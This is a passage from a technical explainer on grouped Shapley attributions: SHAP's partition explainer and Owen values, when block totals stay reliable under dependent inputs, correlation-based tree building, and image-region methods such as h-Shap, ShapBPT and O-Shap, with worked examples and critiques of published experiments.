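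The stronger claim is false. With $c=4$ and $d=0$, $x_2$ gets a value of −3/4, although it never lowers the output in real data. The difference between the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $(c-d)/2$ with or without the tree, so grouping does not make the comparison between them more reliable.

A badly chosen tree can give worse attributions than no tree. If the tree pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$ instead, $x_2$ becomes its own block and gets $(1-c)/2$. For $c=4$ this is −3/2, which is further from anything that happens in real data than −1, the Shapley value without a tree.

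### Why totals are safe when the blocks are independent

The pair's total was safe because the pair is independent of $x_3$, and the argument holds for any number of blocks. Suppose the blocks are mutually independent, so that knowing the contents of some of them changes no probability for the others. Let $U$ be the union of any of these blocks. The visible inputs $x_U$ then carry no information about the hidden ones, which means that $p(z \mid x_U)=p(z)$ and

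$$v_{\text{cond}}(U)=\int f(x_U,z)\,p(z\mid x_U)\,dz=\int f(x_U,z)\,p(z)\,dz=v_{\text{marg}}(U).$$

The explainer splits a block's total among its members without changing it, so the total depends on $v$ only at unions of whole blocks. If the blocks are independent of each other, the marginal and conditional versions of $v$ agree at these unions and give each block the same total. This holds however strongly the inputs inside a block depend on each other, because the masker takes all of a hidden block's values from a single background row.

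*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the Owen value and several related rules, and extends it to nested groups. If the blocks at one level of a tree are independent, the marginal and conditional totals agree for those blocks and all the larger blocks above them. If the blocks are only weakly dependent, the totals agree approximately.

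The blocks have to be mutually independent, so checking them two at a time is not enough. For example, two inputs could be independent fair coin flips, and a third could record whether they match. Any two of these inputs are independent, but the values of any two determine the third.

For a check with background data, let the four real inputs in our example be equally common. Both value functions then give $v(\emptyset)=1/4$, $v(\{1,2\})=v(\{3\})=1/2$ and $v(\{1,2,3\})=1$, so the pair's total is

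$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\bigr)+\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr]=\tfrac38 ,$$

and $x_3$ also gets 3/8. Inside the pair, the conditional version gives each input 3/16. The marginal version gives $x_1$ a value of $3(1+c-d)/16$, which for $c=4$ and $d=0$ means 15/16 for $x_1$ and −9/16 for $x_2$.

Adding up ordinary Shapley values within a group doesn't have the same effect. With this background data, the marginal Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 5/12 if $c=d=0$ and to 1/4 if $c=4$ and $d=0$, while the conditional ones add up to 1/3. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the marginal and conditional sums agree if the groups are independent and the model is additive across them. Our model isn't additive across the groups, because the effect of $x_3$ depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

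Grouping also solves the problem with copies that Kumar and colleagues raised, at least for block totals. When the copy $x_2$ is in a block with its original, $x_1$, the block and $x_3$ get 3/8 each, the same as $x_1$ and $x_3$ got without the copy.

### What happens when the blocks are dependent

Now let $x_3$ depend on the pair. Suppose $x_3$ is always 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1, so that only (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1) occur. The input (1,1,0) has become impossible, and the model's output for it is another arbitrary number, $e$. With (0,0,0) as the reference, the totals are

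$$\text{pair: } \tfrac12\bigl[e+1\bigr], \qquad x_3\text{: } \tfrac12\bigl[0+(1-e)\bigr].$$

For $e=4$, the pair gets 5/2 and $x_3$ gets −3/2. This is the same failure as before, one level higher in the tree. Using the three real inputs as background data, equally often, weakens the effect without removing it:

| Value function | Pair | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, $e=0$ | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Marginal, $e=4$ | 7/6 | −1/2 |
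| Conditional, any $e$ | 7/12 | 1/12 |

The documentation's claim, read literally, still holds here because neither total depends on $c$ or $d$, the outputs for inputs that break the correlation inside the pair. The totals do depend on $e$, because the masker now breaks the dependence between the pair and $x_3$, a dependence the claim doesn't cover.

Grouping replaces the assumption that all inputs are independent with the weaker assumption that the blocks are independent of each other. Putting every input into one block always satisfies the weaker assumption, but then the only value left is the prediction minus the base value.

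Equal totals do not prove that the blocks are independent, either. Suppose all four original inputs occur, but $x_3$ matches the pair in 80% of cases, with 0 and 1 equally common. With only $x_3$ visible, the marginal value function gives 0.5 and the conditional one gives 0.8. The two versions differ by the same amount when only the pair is visible, so the differences cancel and both versions give each block 0.3.

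### Block totals in trained models

In the examples above, we could freely choose the outputs for impossible inputs. Miroshnikov and colleagues tested how much explanations vary between models that learned these outputs from data. They generated two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that were both close to functions of one hidden variable and almost linearly related. A third input, $X_3$, was independent of both. The outcome was $3X_2X_3$ plus a little noise, so $X_1$ was not part of the true rule.

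Miroshnikov and colleagues trained two kinds of boosted decision trees on the same 25,000 examples. The root mean square difference between the models' predictions was about 0.09, but one model barely used $X_1$ and the other relied on it heavily. The marginal Shapley values differed between the models by 0.181 for $X_1$ and 0.186 for $X_2$. When the researchers treated $X_1$ and $X_2$ as one player, its value differed by only 0.052.

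They then trained one kind of model on five datasets that differed in how much noise separated $X_1$ from $X_2$, and compared each model with the true rule. The table gives the root-mean-square differences in predictions and in marginal values:

| Noise variance | Predictions | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
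| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

The models were about equally accurate. As the two inputs became more dependent on each other, the data put less constraint on how a model divided its reliance between them, and their separate Shapley values moved further from those of the true rule. The value of the pair stayed close to that of the true rule throughout. This is good evidence for the theory under favourable conditions, because the pair was exactly independent of $X_3$ and the experimenters knew the right groups in advance.

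Real data seldom have such clean groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues also trained two models to predict which credit-card clients would default, using 20 inputs from a public dataset. They used the two-step Shapley value, a relative of the Owen value that gives the same group totals. The models differed less in their group values than in their individual values. With only six groups left, the total difference in group values was about the size of the difference in predictions. Part of this reduction is automatic, because coarser groups leave fewer ways for two explanations to differ.

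In the same data, grouping changed the ranking. Six of the inputs were past bill amounts, which depend strongly on one another. Each ranked below the client's credit limit, but together they ranked above it. Aas and colleagues had warned that even with well-estimated Shapley values, when importance is divided among many correlated inputs, none of them may appear among the ten most important, although the group matters a great deal.

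### Fewer impossible inputs, less detail

If the split inside a tight block is unreliable, a small evaluation budget can keep the explainer from making it. In the three-input example with the reference (0,0,0), a budget of four covers the two initial runs and the first split, all on real inputs. The explainer then divides the pair's 1/2 evenly, so the values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for every $c$ and $d$. With a budget of six, it also runs the model on (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). For $c=4$ and $d=0$, this changes the pair's values from 1/4 and 1/4 to 5/4 and −3/4.

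When the calculation stops at the pair, it divides the pair's total evenly by default, so the separate values don't show how much either input contributes. For example, the model with $c=1$ and $d=0$ ignores $x_2$, but a budget of four still gives $x_2$ a value of 1/4, while a complete calculation correctly gives it 0. Anyone who stops at the pair should report only the pair's total.

The difference in the number of impossible inputs is larger with more inputs. Take eight inputs that form four pairs of exact copies, with a balanced tree that has the pairs at its second-lowest level:

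| Calculation | Coalitions | Coalitions that separate a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, stopping at the pairs | 12 | 0 |
| Tree, down to single inputs | 44 | 32 |
| All coalitions, as in the Shapley value | 256 | 240 |

Even the complete tree separates only one pair at a time, whereas an ordinary coalition can separate all four. More generally, according to Miroshnikov and colleagues, refining a partition keeps the coarser partition's mixtures of visible and replaced values and adds new ones.

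A small evaluation budget doesn't reliably keep correlated inputs together. The explainer prioritizes large changes in output, so it may split a tightly correlated pair while more loosely correlated blocks are still whole. This is more likely when the model gives an extreme output for an impossible input. For tabular data with known groups, it is safer to treat each group as a single player and never split it.

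### Building a tree from correlations

For tables, SHAP's function for building partition trees clusters the inputs by correlation unless the user chooses another distance measure. The Partition masker has the same default. Its documentation lists 21 alternatives from the scientific library SciPy but suggests correlation in most cases.

SciPy defines the correlation distance as $1-r$, where $r$ is the linear correlation. Inputs with a correlation of 1 have a distance of 0 and uncorrelated inputs have a distance of 1, but inputs with a correlation of −0.9 have a distance of 1.9. The clustering therefore tends to put strongly negatively correlated inputs far apart, although they depend on each other as much as inputs with a correlation of +0.9. The BBVA tutorial avoids this by using $1-|r|$ instead. Aas and colleagues also ignored the sign when they clustered inputs by Kendall's $\tau$, a rank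 correlation.

Neither measure detects every kind of dependence. Miroshnikov and colleagues built a test with seven inputs in three independent groups:

- $X_0$, its square, its sine and half its value, the last three with added noise
- $X_4$, which is independent of everything else
- $X_5$ and $X_6$, the coordinates of points on a noisy circle

Clustering by absolute correlation, with a cut-off distance of 0.7, grouped only $X_0$ with its half and left the other five inputs ungrouped. Clustering by the maximal information coefficient (MIC) recovered all three groups. The MIC is calculated by laying grids of different sizes over the scatter plot of two inputs, measuring how much information a point's column gives about its row, scaling each result to between 0 and 1, and taking the highest value. It is zero only if the two inputs are independent. However, it compares inputs two at a time,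 so it would miss the dependence between the two coins and the input that records whether they match.

The rule for merging clusters also matters. The tutorial and Aas and colleagues both use complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their two least similar members. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, 0.8 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, and 0.5 between $x_1$ and $x_3$. Complete linkage first joins $x_1$ and $x_2$, then puts $x_3$ at a distance of $1-0.5=0.5$ from them. A cut-off of 0.4 would leave $x_3$ in a separate block, despite its correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$. Block totals are safe only if different blocks are independent, but complete linkage only ensures that inputs within a block are similar. Single linkage, which uses the two most similar members, is better suited because it keeps every pair of inputs in different blocks at least as far apart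 as the cut-off.

A binary tree also has to join all the inputs, so its top split always produces two blocks, even if the inputs don't divide into independent groups. The shape of the tree alone doesn't show how strongly the blocks depend on each other, so a user should check this before trusting block totals.

Users can also group inputs by meaning. SHAP's California housing notebook does this with CoalitionExplainer, and one of its groupings combines an area's median income with its population as "neighbours". The BBVA tutorial, which uses the same data, gives these two inputs as an example of relatively independent ones. Grouping them can make an explanation easier to read, but it doesn't make the group totals more reliable if income also depends on inputs in other groups.

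The tutorial compares KernelSHAP with the partition explainer on a model of house prices with seven inputs and reports that, for one record, the credit for median income differs significantly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the two calculations also use different background data. The code passes 2,520 background rows to KernelSHAP but leaves the Partition masker at its default limit of 100. The tutorial also has no true values that could show which result is better.

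### Making the groups the only players

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies Shapley's formula to groups and does not divide a group's credit among its inputs. It uses the conditional value function, so the groups do not need to be independent. It still requires estimates of conditional distributions, but for far fewer coalitions. Going from 50 inputs to five groups reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

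Jullum and colleagues prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' Shapley values if the groups are independent and the model is additive across them. They then violated these conditions in simulations with ten normally distributed inputs in three or five groups. In models with no interactions between groups, the difference between the group's value and the sum grew with the correlation between inputs, but it stayed small when the correlation was strong only inside the groups. The difference was large for a model with non-linear interactions between groups, even when all the inputs were independent. Interactions that were simple products of two inputs from different groups did not cause such a difference, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

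Their practical example is a random forest that predicts car insurance claims from 23 inputs, grouped into personal information, track record and the car itself. For a 37-year-old father with a recent claim, a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the track record raised the predicted probability significantly. This is plausible, but there are no true values to compare it with. Personal information such as income is probably correlated with the value of the car, so a marginal masker would create unlikely combinations of drivers and cars even with only three groups. A conditional masker avoids this but may credit a group that the model doesn't use.

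### Grouping by interaction instead of dependence

Another way to form groups is to look at the model. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, put inputs into the same group if they interact. If we measure $v$ from the base value, two sets of inputs $A$ and $B$ interact when

$$v(A\cup B)-v(B)\neq v(A),$$

that is, when the effect of showing $A$ depends on whether $B$ is visible. Their algorithm tests one input against all the others together. If it finds an interaction, it halves the set of other inputs and repeats the test until it has identified the ones responsible. The number of tests grows roughly as $n\log n$ for $n$ inputs. Because the resulting groups do not interact, each group's value is simply $v$ of that group, with no averaging over coalitions.

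For the model $X_1+2X_2X_3$ with independent, mean-zero inputs, the Shapley values for the prediction at (1,1,1) are 1 for each input. Shapley Sets gives 1 to $X_1$ and 2 to $X_2$ and $X_3$ together.

This approach protects against impossible inputs in a different way. If the model is a sum of terms that each use one group, every term receives a combination of values from a single real input, even if the groups depend on each other, so extrapolation cannot distort the group values. The marginal and conditional values may still differ, as they did for the sum of two correlated inputs. But finding the groups requires running the model on mixtures of rows, so a model that behaves oddly only on impossible inputs can appear to have interactions that never matter for real data. With a conditional value function, the test also finds dependence in the data.

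Sivill and Flach tested conditional Shapley values on simulated data in which one input was a multiple of another. They trained a boosted-tree model, then added a copy of an input that the true rule did not use and trained a new model. The mean error rose from 0.073 to 0.150 for conditional Shapley values, but only from 0.071 to 0.074 for Shapley Sets. This supports the idea that grouping protects against copies. Another of their tests is less informative because they defined the "true" value of each input as the total for its whole group, which a method that divides the total among the members could not match. In that test, on three functions with interacting inputs, Shapley Sets had no error and the Shapley values had large ones.

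Shapley Sets depends on a threshold for how large an interaction must be to count. Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied considerably with this threshold when they used the conditional value function. They also note that the method is of little use if all the inputs interact. For example, the output of the three-input model with $c=d=0$ is the product of the inputs, so Shapley Sets would put all three into one group with a value of 1.

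## How are image regions grouped, and how much does the grouping change the result?

SHAP uses correlations between inputs to build its partition tree for tables, but not for images. According to SHAP's documentation, the image masker divides a picture by "axis-aligned splits". Rashid and colleagues write that each split cuts a rectangle in half along its longer side, until only single pixels remain. The splits depend only on the picture's dimensions, so all photographs of the same size get the same tree.

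The red, green and blue numbers in a colour pixel each get their own SHAP value. In SHAP's example notebook *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition*, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values for each class. The colour axis has a length of only three, so a rule that always cuts the longest side doesn't separate the colours until a region is a few pixels wide. An ordinary budget of model evaluations runs out long before that, so the three colours of a pixel get equal values, which add up to the pixel's value.

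The tree groups pixels by nearness as a substitute for dependence. This works inside a small rectangle, but the first cut through the middle of the image also separates touching pixels, which are as dependent as any other neighbours. The two halves of a photograph are therefore almost never independent, which they would have to be for their block totals to be safe to rely on.

### An object on the midline

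An object's credit can depend on where the cuts fall. Suppose a photograph shows, from left to right, a dog's rear, the dog's front and a ball. The classifier outputs 1 for "playing" when all three are visible, and 0 otherwise. If the first cut is vertical and falls between the dog and the ball, the tree is {{rear, front}, ball}. If the photographer had pointed the camera slightly further left, the same cut would pass through the dog, and the tree would be {rear, {front, ball}}.

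| First cut | Rear | Front | Ball | Whole dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between dog and ball | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| through the dog | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| no tree (Shapley values) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The classifier treats both photographs identically, but the dog gets half the credit in one and three quarters in the other. More model evaluations would not remove this difference, because both values already use the complete trees.

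The cuts also determine how many model runs it takes to locate an object. Suppose a model's score is the visible share of an object's pixels, and the object is a 56-by-56-pixel square in a 224-by-224 image. Only blocks that contain part of the object change the score, so the explainer uses its model runs on them. If the object coincides with one of the sixteen squares at the tree's fourth level, the explainer splits the whole image once, the half containing the object in two contexts, the quarter in four and the eighth in eight. That is 15 splits, or 30 runs.

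If the object is instead at the exact centre of the image, both midlines cut it, and each quadrant contains a piece of 28 by 28 pixels. The explainer has to follow all four pieces down to the sixth level, which takes $1+4+16+32+64+128=245$ splits, or 490 runs, almost the entire default budget of 500. With a budget of 100, it would spread the object's credit over at least four times the object's true area.

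### What a budget buys in pixels

On a 224-by-224 image, four complete levels of the tree give sixteen squares of 56 by 56 pixels, for 170 runs besides the two initial ones. Halving the squares' sides takes two more levels and about sixteen times as many runs:

| Complete levels | Size of each region | Regions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 56 × 56 | 16 | 170 |
| 6 | 28 × 28 | 64 | 2,730 |
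| 8 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 43,690 |

SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, another example notebook, recommends 300 to 500 evaluations. This is enough for the sixteen squares, but not for a complete fifth level.

Adaptive refinement can produce smaller blocks in some parts of the image. If only one region affects the score, and its effect is the same in every context, isolating it at level $k$ takes $2(2^k-1)$ runs. In this ideal case, the default budget reaches level 7, where a block measures 14 by 28 pixels. The blocks are larger when several regions affect the score or the user requests several classes.

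The notebook applies the explainer to ResNet50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its first run uses 100 evaluations for the four most probable classes. From the resulting map, the notebook concludes that the "bump" over a bird's neck made the network choose American egret over crane, heron or flamingo. But with 100 evaluations, the explainer could at best locate an effect to within a block of 28 by 56 pixels, even if the effect was constant and came from a single region. A red patch there is evidence that the block around the neck raised the score, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bump.

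A second run with 5,000 evaluations produces a finer map. It also fills hidden regions by blurring instead of inpainting, so the difference between the two maps cannot be attributed to the number of evaluations alone.

An older edition of SHAP's documentation says it makes sense to leave credit on a whole contiguous block of an image. This is reasonable for a block that covers a dog's head, but less so for one that covers half the head and part of a sofa. The edges of the blocks show where the explainer stopped dividing the image, not the boundaries of anything the classifier detects.

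### Scores for comparing maps

Researchers have proposed trees that fit the content of a picture better, and they use several scores to compare the resulting maps. Rashid and colleagues use four. Let $N$ be the set of all pixels, $S^{[q]}$ the fraction $q$ of them with the highest values in a map, and $G$ the pixels inside the object's hand-drawn outline.

The insertion score shows the pixels in order, starting with the highest value, and averages the model's output along the way. The deletion score hides them in the same order:

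$$\text{insertion}=\int_0^1 v\bigl(S^{[q]}\bigr)\,dq,\qquad \text{deletion}=\int_0^1 v\bigl(N\setminus S^{[q]}\bigr)\,dq .$$

The outputs are first rescaled to the range 0 to 1. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

The overlap scores compare a map with the outline. For any cut-off $q$, the intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that lie in both $S^{[q]}$ and $G$, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. One score is the highest IoU over all cut-offs, and the other is the average.

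The averages are hard to read on their own because they depend on the object's size. Suppose the object covers a share $g$ of the image, the model's score is the visible share of the object, and the map ranks every object pixel above every other pixel. Its insertion score is $1-g/2$, and its average IoU is

$$\int_0^g \frac{q}{g}\,dq+\int_g^1\frac{g}{q}\,dq=\frac g2+g\ln\frac1g .$$

For an object that covers 20% of the image, this perfect map has an insertion score of 0.9, a highest IoU of 1 and an average IoU of only 0.42. For an object that covers 5%, the average IoU falls to 0.17.

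A high overlap score means that a map looks right to a person, but the model may not use the object at all. If a classifier recognises sheep by the grass around them, a correct map highlights the grass and gets a low score. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the outline may not match what a model has learned, but argue that this does not bias the comparison because the same conditions apply to all methods.

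That argument fails when one of the methods follows object outlines. Suppose a classifier uses only a dog's head, which makes up 30% of the dog. A map that marks exactly the head reaches an IoU of at most 0.3 with the whole dog. A map that spreads the head's credit evenly over the whole dog reaches an IoU of 1, although it describes the classifier less accurately.

Insertion and deletion avoid this problem because they use the model's output instead of an outline. But they run the model on partly masked images, so they have the same problem with unrealistic inputs as the explanations they test. They also depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so they don't measure whether the values have the right size.

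Correct Shapley values do not always get the highest insertion score either. Suppose that showing either of a dog's eyes raises the model's output by 0.5, the second eye adds nothing, and the tail adds 0.3. The Shapley values are 0.25 for each eye and 0.3 for the tail, so the tail is shown first and the outputs are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. If a map instead assigns 0.5 to one eye, 0 to the other and 0.3 to the tail, the first eye is shown first. The outputs are then 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which give a higher insertion score.

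### Discarding empty quadrants

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) proposes h-Shap, a method that can reach small objects with fewer model runs by abandoning regions that seem to contain nothing relevant. It cuts the image into four quadrants, runs the model on all 16 combinations of them, and calculates each quadrant's exact Shapley value. It keeps the quadrants whose values exceed a threshold, cuts each of these into four, and repeats the calculation with everything outside the quadrant hidden.

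The search ends when the regions reach a minimum size. All pixels in the remaining regions then get the same positive value, and all others get zero. The final map has no negative values, so it cannot show evidence against a class.

The partition explainer produces the same four quadrants with two successive cuts, but it pairs them and uses only 12 of the 16 combinations. Within a single step, h-Shap therefore treats the quadrants more evenly, but it refines each one only with the rest of the image hidden.

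This shortcut relies on an assumption from multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning that labels collections rather than their members. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if at least one of its cells is infected. If an image has $k$ relevant pixels and any one of them is enough for an output of 1, the symmetry and dummy axioms require that each relevant pixel have a Shapley value of $1/k$ and every other pixel a value of 0. h-Shap's map is then exact if the search continues to single pixels.

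For an image with $n$ pixels, $k$ of them relevant, the search takes at most $16k\log_4 n$ runs. On a 256-by-256 image, that is at most 128 runs for each relevant pixel. A larger minimum region size requires fewer runs but produces a coarser map. For a minimum size of $s$ pixels, Teneggi and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between the map and the true Shapley values is at least $1/\sqrt{s}$. This guarantee is weak for large regions, at only 0.1 for squares of 10 by 10 pixels.

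The assumption fails once the regions are smaller than the object. On blood smears, the maps failed when the minimum region size was 5 by 5 pixels, because the classifier could not recognise an infected cell from such a small piece.

A cell on a midline can cause the same failure much earlier. Suppose the classifier can't recognize the cell from either half alone. The two quadrants containing the halves each get positive credit, because together they show the whole cell. But h-Shap hides one quadrant while it searches inside the other, so no part of the quadrant being searched changes the output, and h-Shap finds nothing. The partition explainer can still find the cell, because it also splits each block with its sibling visible.

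Teneggi and colleagues regard objects that fall between quadrants as a minor limitation. They suggest repeating the explanation on shifted copies of the image and averaging the results. Doing the same with SHAP would make its maps depend less on where the midlines fall, but it would require more model runs.

They tested h-Shap on three yes-or-no tasks:

- Does a synthetic image of 100 by 120 pixels contain a cross among other coloured shapes? They trained a small convolutional network for this and explained 300 images with one cross and 300 with six.
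- Does a blood smear of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels contain a trophozoite, a growth stage of the malaria parasite? They adapted ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and explained 112 correctly classified smears.
- Does a street scene of 960 by 1,280 pixels contain a green traffic light? They again used ResNet18 and explained 300 correctly classified scenes.

The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on the first two tasks and about 95% on the third. Teneggi and colleagues compared h-Shap with the partition explainer, with two SHAP explainers that work inside the neural network, and with LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME hides random sets of image segments and fits a linear model to the outputs. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from a network's gradients. To score each map, the researchers counted every pixel with a value above one millionth as relevant and calculated the $F_1$ score, another measure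 of overlap, equal to $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

In all three tasks, h-Shap had a higher $F_1$ score than the other Shapley-based methods and was ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster, and its maps were less accurate.

These tasks suit h-Shap because one small object determines each label. The scoring also favors h-Shap because it sets discarded regions to exactly zero, while the partition explainer does not filter out faint values. A quarter of a synthetic image has 3,000 pixels, so if credit is spread evenly across it, the whole quarter counts as relevant once its total credit exceeds 0.003.

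Resolution also matters, because on a blood smear of this size, four complete levels of SHAP's tree give blocks of 300 by 400 pixels, much larger than a cell. The experiments are good evidence that h-Shap quickly finds small objects that are each enough to determine the classification, but they do not cover classifiers that combine evidence from several parts of an image.

### Merging pixels by colour

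Rashid and colleagues keep the partition explainer's rule for dividing credit and replace its rectangles. Their method, ShapBPT, builds a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers developed for image compression and search. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions $T_i$ and $T_j$ with the smallest distance

$$\text{dist}(T_i,T_j)=\text{colour}^2\cdot\text{area}\cdot\sqrt{\text{perimeter}} .$$

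All three quantities describe the merged region. The colour term takes the difference between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel, squares it and adds up the three squares. If two patches of fur together span a range of 20 in each channel, the term is $3\cdot20^2=1{,}200$. If a patch of fur and a patch of grass together span a range of 100, the term is 30,000, so the distance is 25 times as large for the same area and perimeter. The fur therefore tends to merge first. Because the colour term depends only on the most extreme values, a single white glint can delay the merging of a whole region.

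The area term favours small regions, which keeps the tree roughly balanced. Rashid and colleagues tested the perimeter and colour terms on 100 images with a budget of 100 evaluations. Removing the perimeter term lowered the highest IoU by 3.8% and the average IoU by 2.7%. Removing the colour term lowered the highest IoU by 24.4% and the average by 12.6%.

The explainer then works down the tree as usual. If the object is a single block near the top, a few splits are enough to isolate it. Unlike LIME, which fixes its segments in advance, ShapBPT can keep dividing a region that turns out to matter.

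Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangles and LIME, each with 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations, and with up to five methods that use a network's gradients or internal layers. They ran seven experiments:

| Model | Task | Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | classifying objects | 574 |
| Ideal linear model | scoring the visible share of an object | 574 |
| SwinViT, a vision transformer | classifying objects | 621 |
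| ViT-Base16, a vision transformer | classifying objects | 593 |
| YOLO11s | detecting objects | 274 |
| Convolutional network | recognising brown hair and glasses | 106, 400 or 436 |
| VAE-GAN | finding defects in hazelnuts | 280 |

The paper gives three different numbers for the faces. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT did better than SHAP's rectangles on all four scores, and it needed only 100 evaluations to do better than most of the other methods. With ResNet50, however, SHAP's rectangles had a slightly better insertion score and a worse deletion score, and Grad-CAM's overlap scores were similar to ShapBPT's. The significance tests show only that the methods did not all have the same average score, and don't identify which ones differed.

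The ResNet50 experiment replaces hidden pixels with uniform grey. If ShapBPT hides a dog-shaped region, the network may still classify the image as a dog from the grey silhouette. Trees that follow object outlines can therefore change what information remains in the masked images, as well as how the pixels are grouped.

With SwinViT, all methods except ShapBPT credited much of the background. Rashid and colleagues interpret this as confusion, but the maps might also be accurate. Vision transformers are known to cope well with partly hidden objects, and a model with this ability may use an object's surroundings. The overlap scores cannot distinguish a noisy map from an accurate map of a model that uses the background.

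### The ideal model and the preference study

The second experiment avoids this uncertainty. Its model has no neural network and simply returns

$$v_{\text{lin}}(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},$$

the visible share of the object's pixels. The correct explanation is therefore known. Every pixel in $G$ should get $1/|G|$, and all others should get zero. ShapBPT scored better than SHAP's rectangles at each of the three budgets. When Rashid and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 evaluations, the rectangles needed a much larger budget to reach similar scores.

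Since this model is additive, every complete tree gives the same values, so the two methods differ only because refinement stopped before the trees were complete. The experiment is strong evidence that a colour-based tree locates outlined objects faster, but it is not evidence about which tree gives better final values for a model with interactions, like the one for the dog and the ball. The experiments with trained networks do not settle this either, because they do not separate the tree's effect on the final values from its effect on speed.

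Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students with a background in machine learning to rank four maps for each of four photographs by how much the maps helped them understand the classification. The students did not know which method had produced which map.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

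SHAP's rectangles came last in 38 of the 80 rankings. The difference between them and ShapBPT is statistically significant ($p=0.00008$), but ShapBPT's lead over Grad-CAM ($p=0.079$) and LIME ($p=0.092$) is not significant at the usual 5% level. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary.

The participants said they liked ShapBPT's crisp maps, with little noise or blur. They had no way to check whether a map accurately described the network, so their preference is evidence only that the maps are easy to read.

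### Consistency between coarse and fine regions

Zhou and colleagues argue that a tree for images must meet a formal condition they call the $\mathcal T$-property, which requires coarse segments and the finer segments inside them to be consistent with each other. They say that grouped values can be unstable or misleading without it, and that two common ways of dividing an image violate it: SHAP's axis-aligned grid and SLIC, an algorithm that clusters pixels by position and colour.

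Their own method, O-Shap, finds the coarse regions by detecting edges, then forms the finer levels by merging regions in a graph whose connections depend partly on attributions. They prove that this procedure satisfies their condition and report that the computation it requires grows at a rate between the square and the cube of the number of inputs.

The condition concerns whether the groups make sense. The Owen value is defined even when they don't. SHAP's rectangles nest perfectly, so the formula and its axioms apply to them as they do to any other tree. O-Shap uses attributions to build its tree, so two models may get different trees for the same photograph. Additivity then no longer applies across their explanations, because it requires a fixed tree.

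The dummy axiom requires a value of zero only for a pixel that never changes the output, whichever other pixels are visible. Having no effect while its neighbours are visible is not enough. If every pixel in a region met the axiom's condition, one could add them one by one without changing the output, so the region as a whole could not matter either. Part of Zhou and colleagues' case for O-Shap is therefore mistaken, because they claim that the axiom fails for images when each pixel in a region has no effect but the region does.

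Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap on five image datasets and one tabular dataset, against seven variants of SHAP, including the axis-aligned and SLIC versions. They report more precise and coherent attributions in less time. These results support O-Shap as a whole, but they do not show that the $\mathcal T$-property is responsible for the improvement, because O-Shap also finds the regions differently.

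Segment Anything, the best-known modern segmentation network, outlines the objects in almost any photograph. Rashid and colleagues point out that the partition explainer cannot use its masks directly as groups, because they can overlap and do not form a hierarchy. They leave to future work the option of resolving the overlaps and then merging neighbouring regions into a tree.

### Appearance and dependence

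Edges and colours don't measure statistical dependence, which is how pixels vary together across many photographs. ShapBPT compares colours within one photograph, so it may put a brown dog in the same block as the brown sofa cushion behind it. It may also keep the dog's dark eyes separate from its fur until late in the merging, although one strongly predicts the other.

Even a perfect outline would not make the blocks independent, because objects usually appear in certain surroundings, such as boats on water. If the first split separates a boat from the water, the masker can still pair the boat with surroundings where boats rarely appear. The guarantee for block totals therefore covers neither these trees nor SHAP's rectangles.

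Teneggi and colleagues defend a weaker, local form of independence for their tasks. They drew the shapes in the synthetic images independently, and a blood cell has little influence on what appears many pixels away in the smear. The assumption is plausible if the regions are at least as large as the objects and do not cut through them. It is much less plausible for ordinary photographs, where even distant regions are related because they belong to the same scene.

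Building a tree from measured correlations between pixel positions would probably not help much for such photographs. Objects can appear anywhere in the frame, so the correlation between two positions depends mainly on their distance, and the tree would again group nearby pixels. This approach could work better for aligned images, such as portraits in which the eyes always occupy about the same pixels. The two eyes could then form one block without touching, which neither SHAP's halving rule nor ShapBPT's merging of adjacent regions allows.

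## What replaces a hidden part of an image, and how does that affect the values?

The masker has to fill the hidden blocks of a photograph with something, however the tree divides it. The options in SHAP's documentation are a fixed picture (usually one plain colour), two kinds of inpainting, and blurring. Each gives one filled-in picture per coalition, so SHAP doesn't average over possible replacements.

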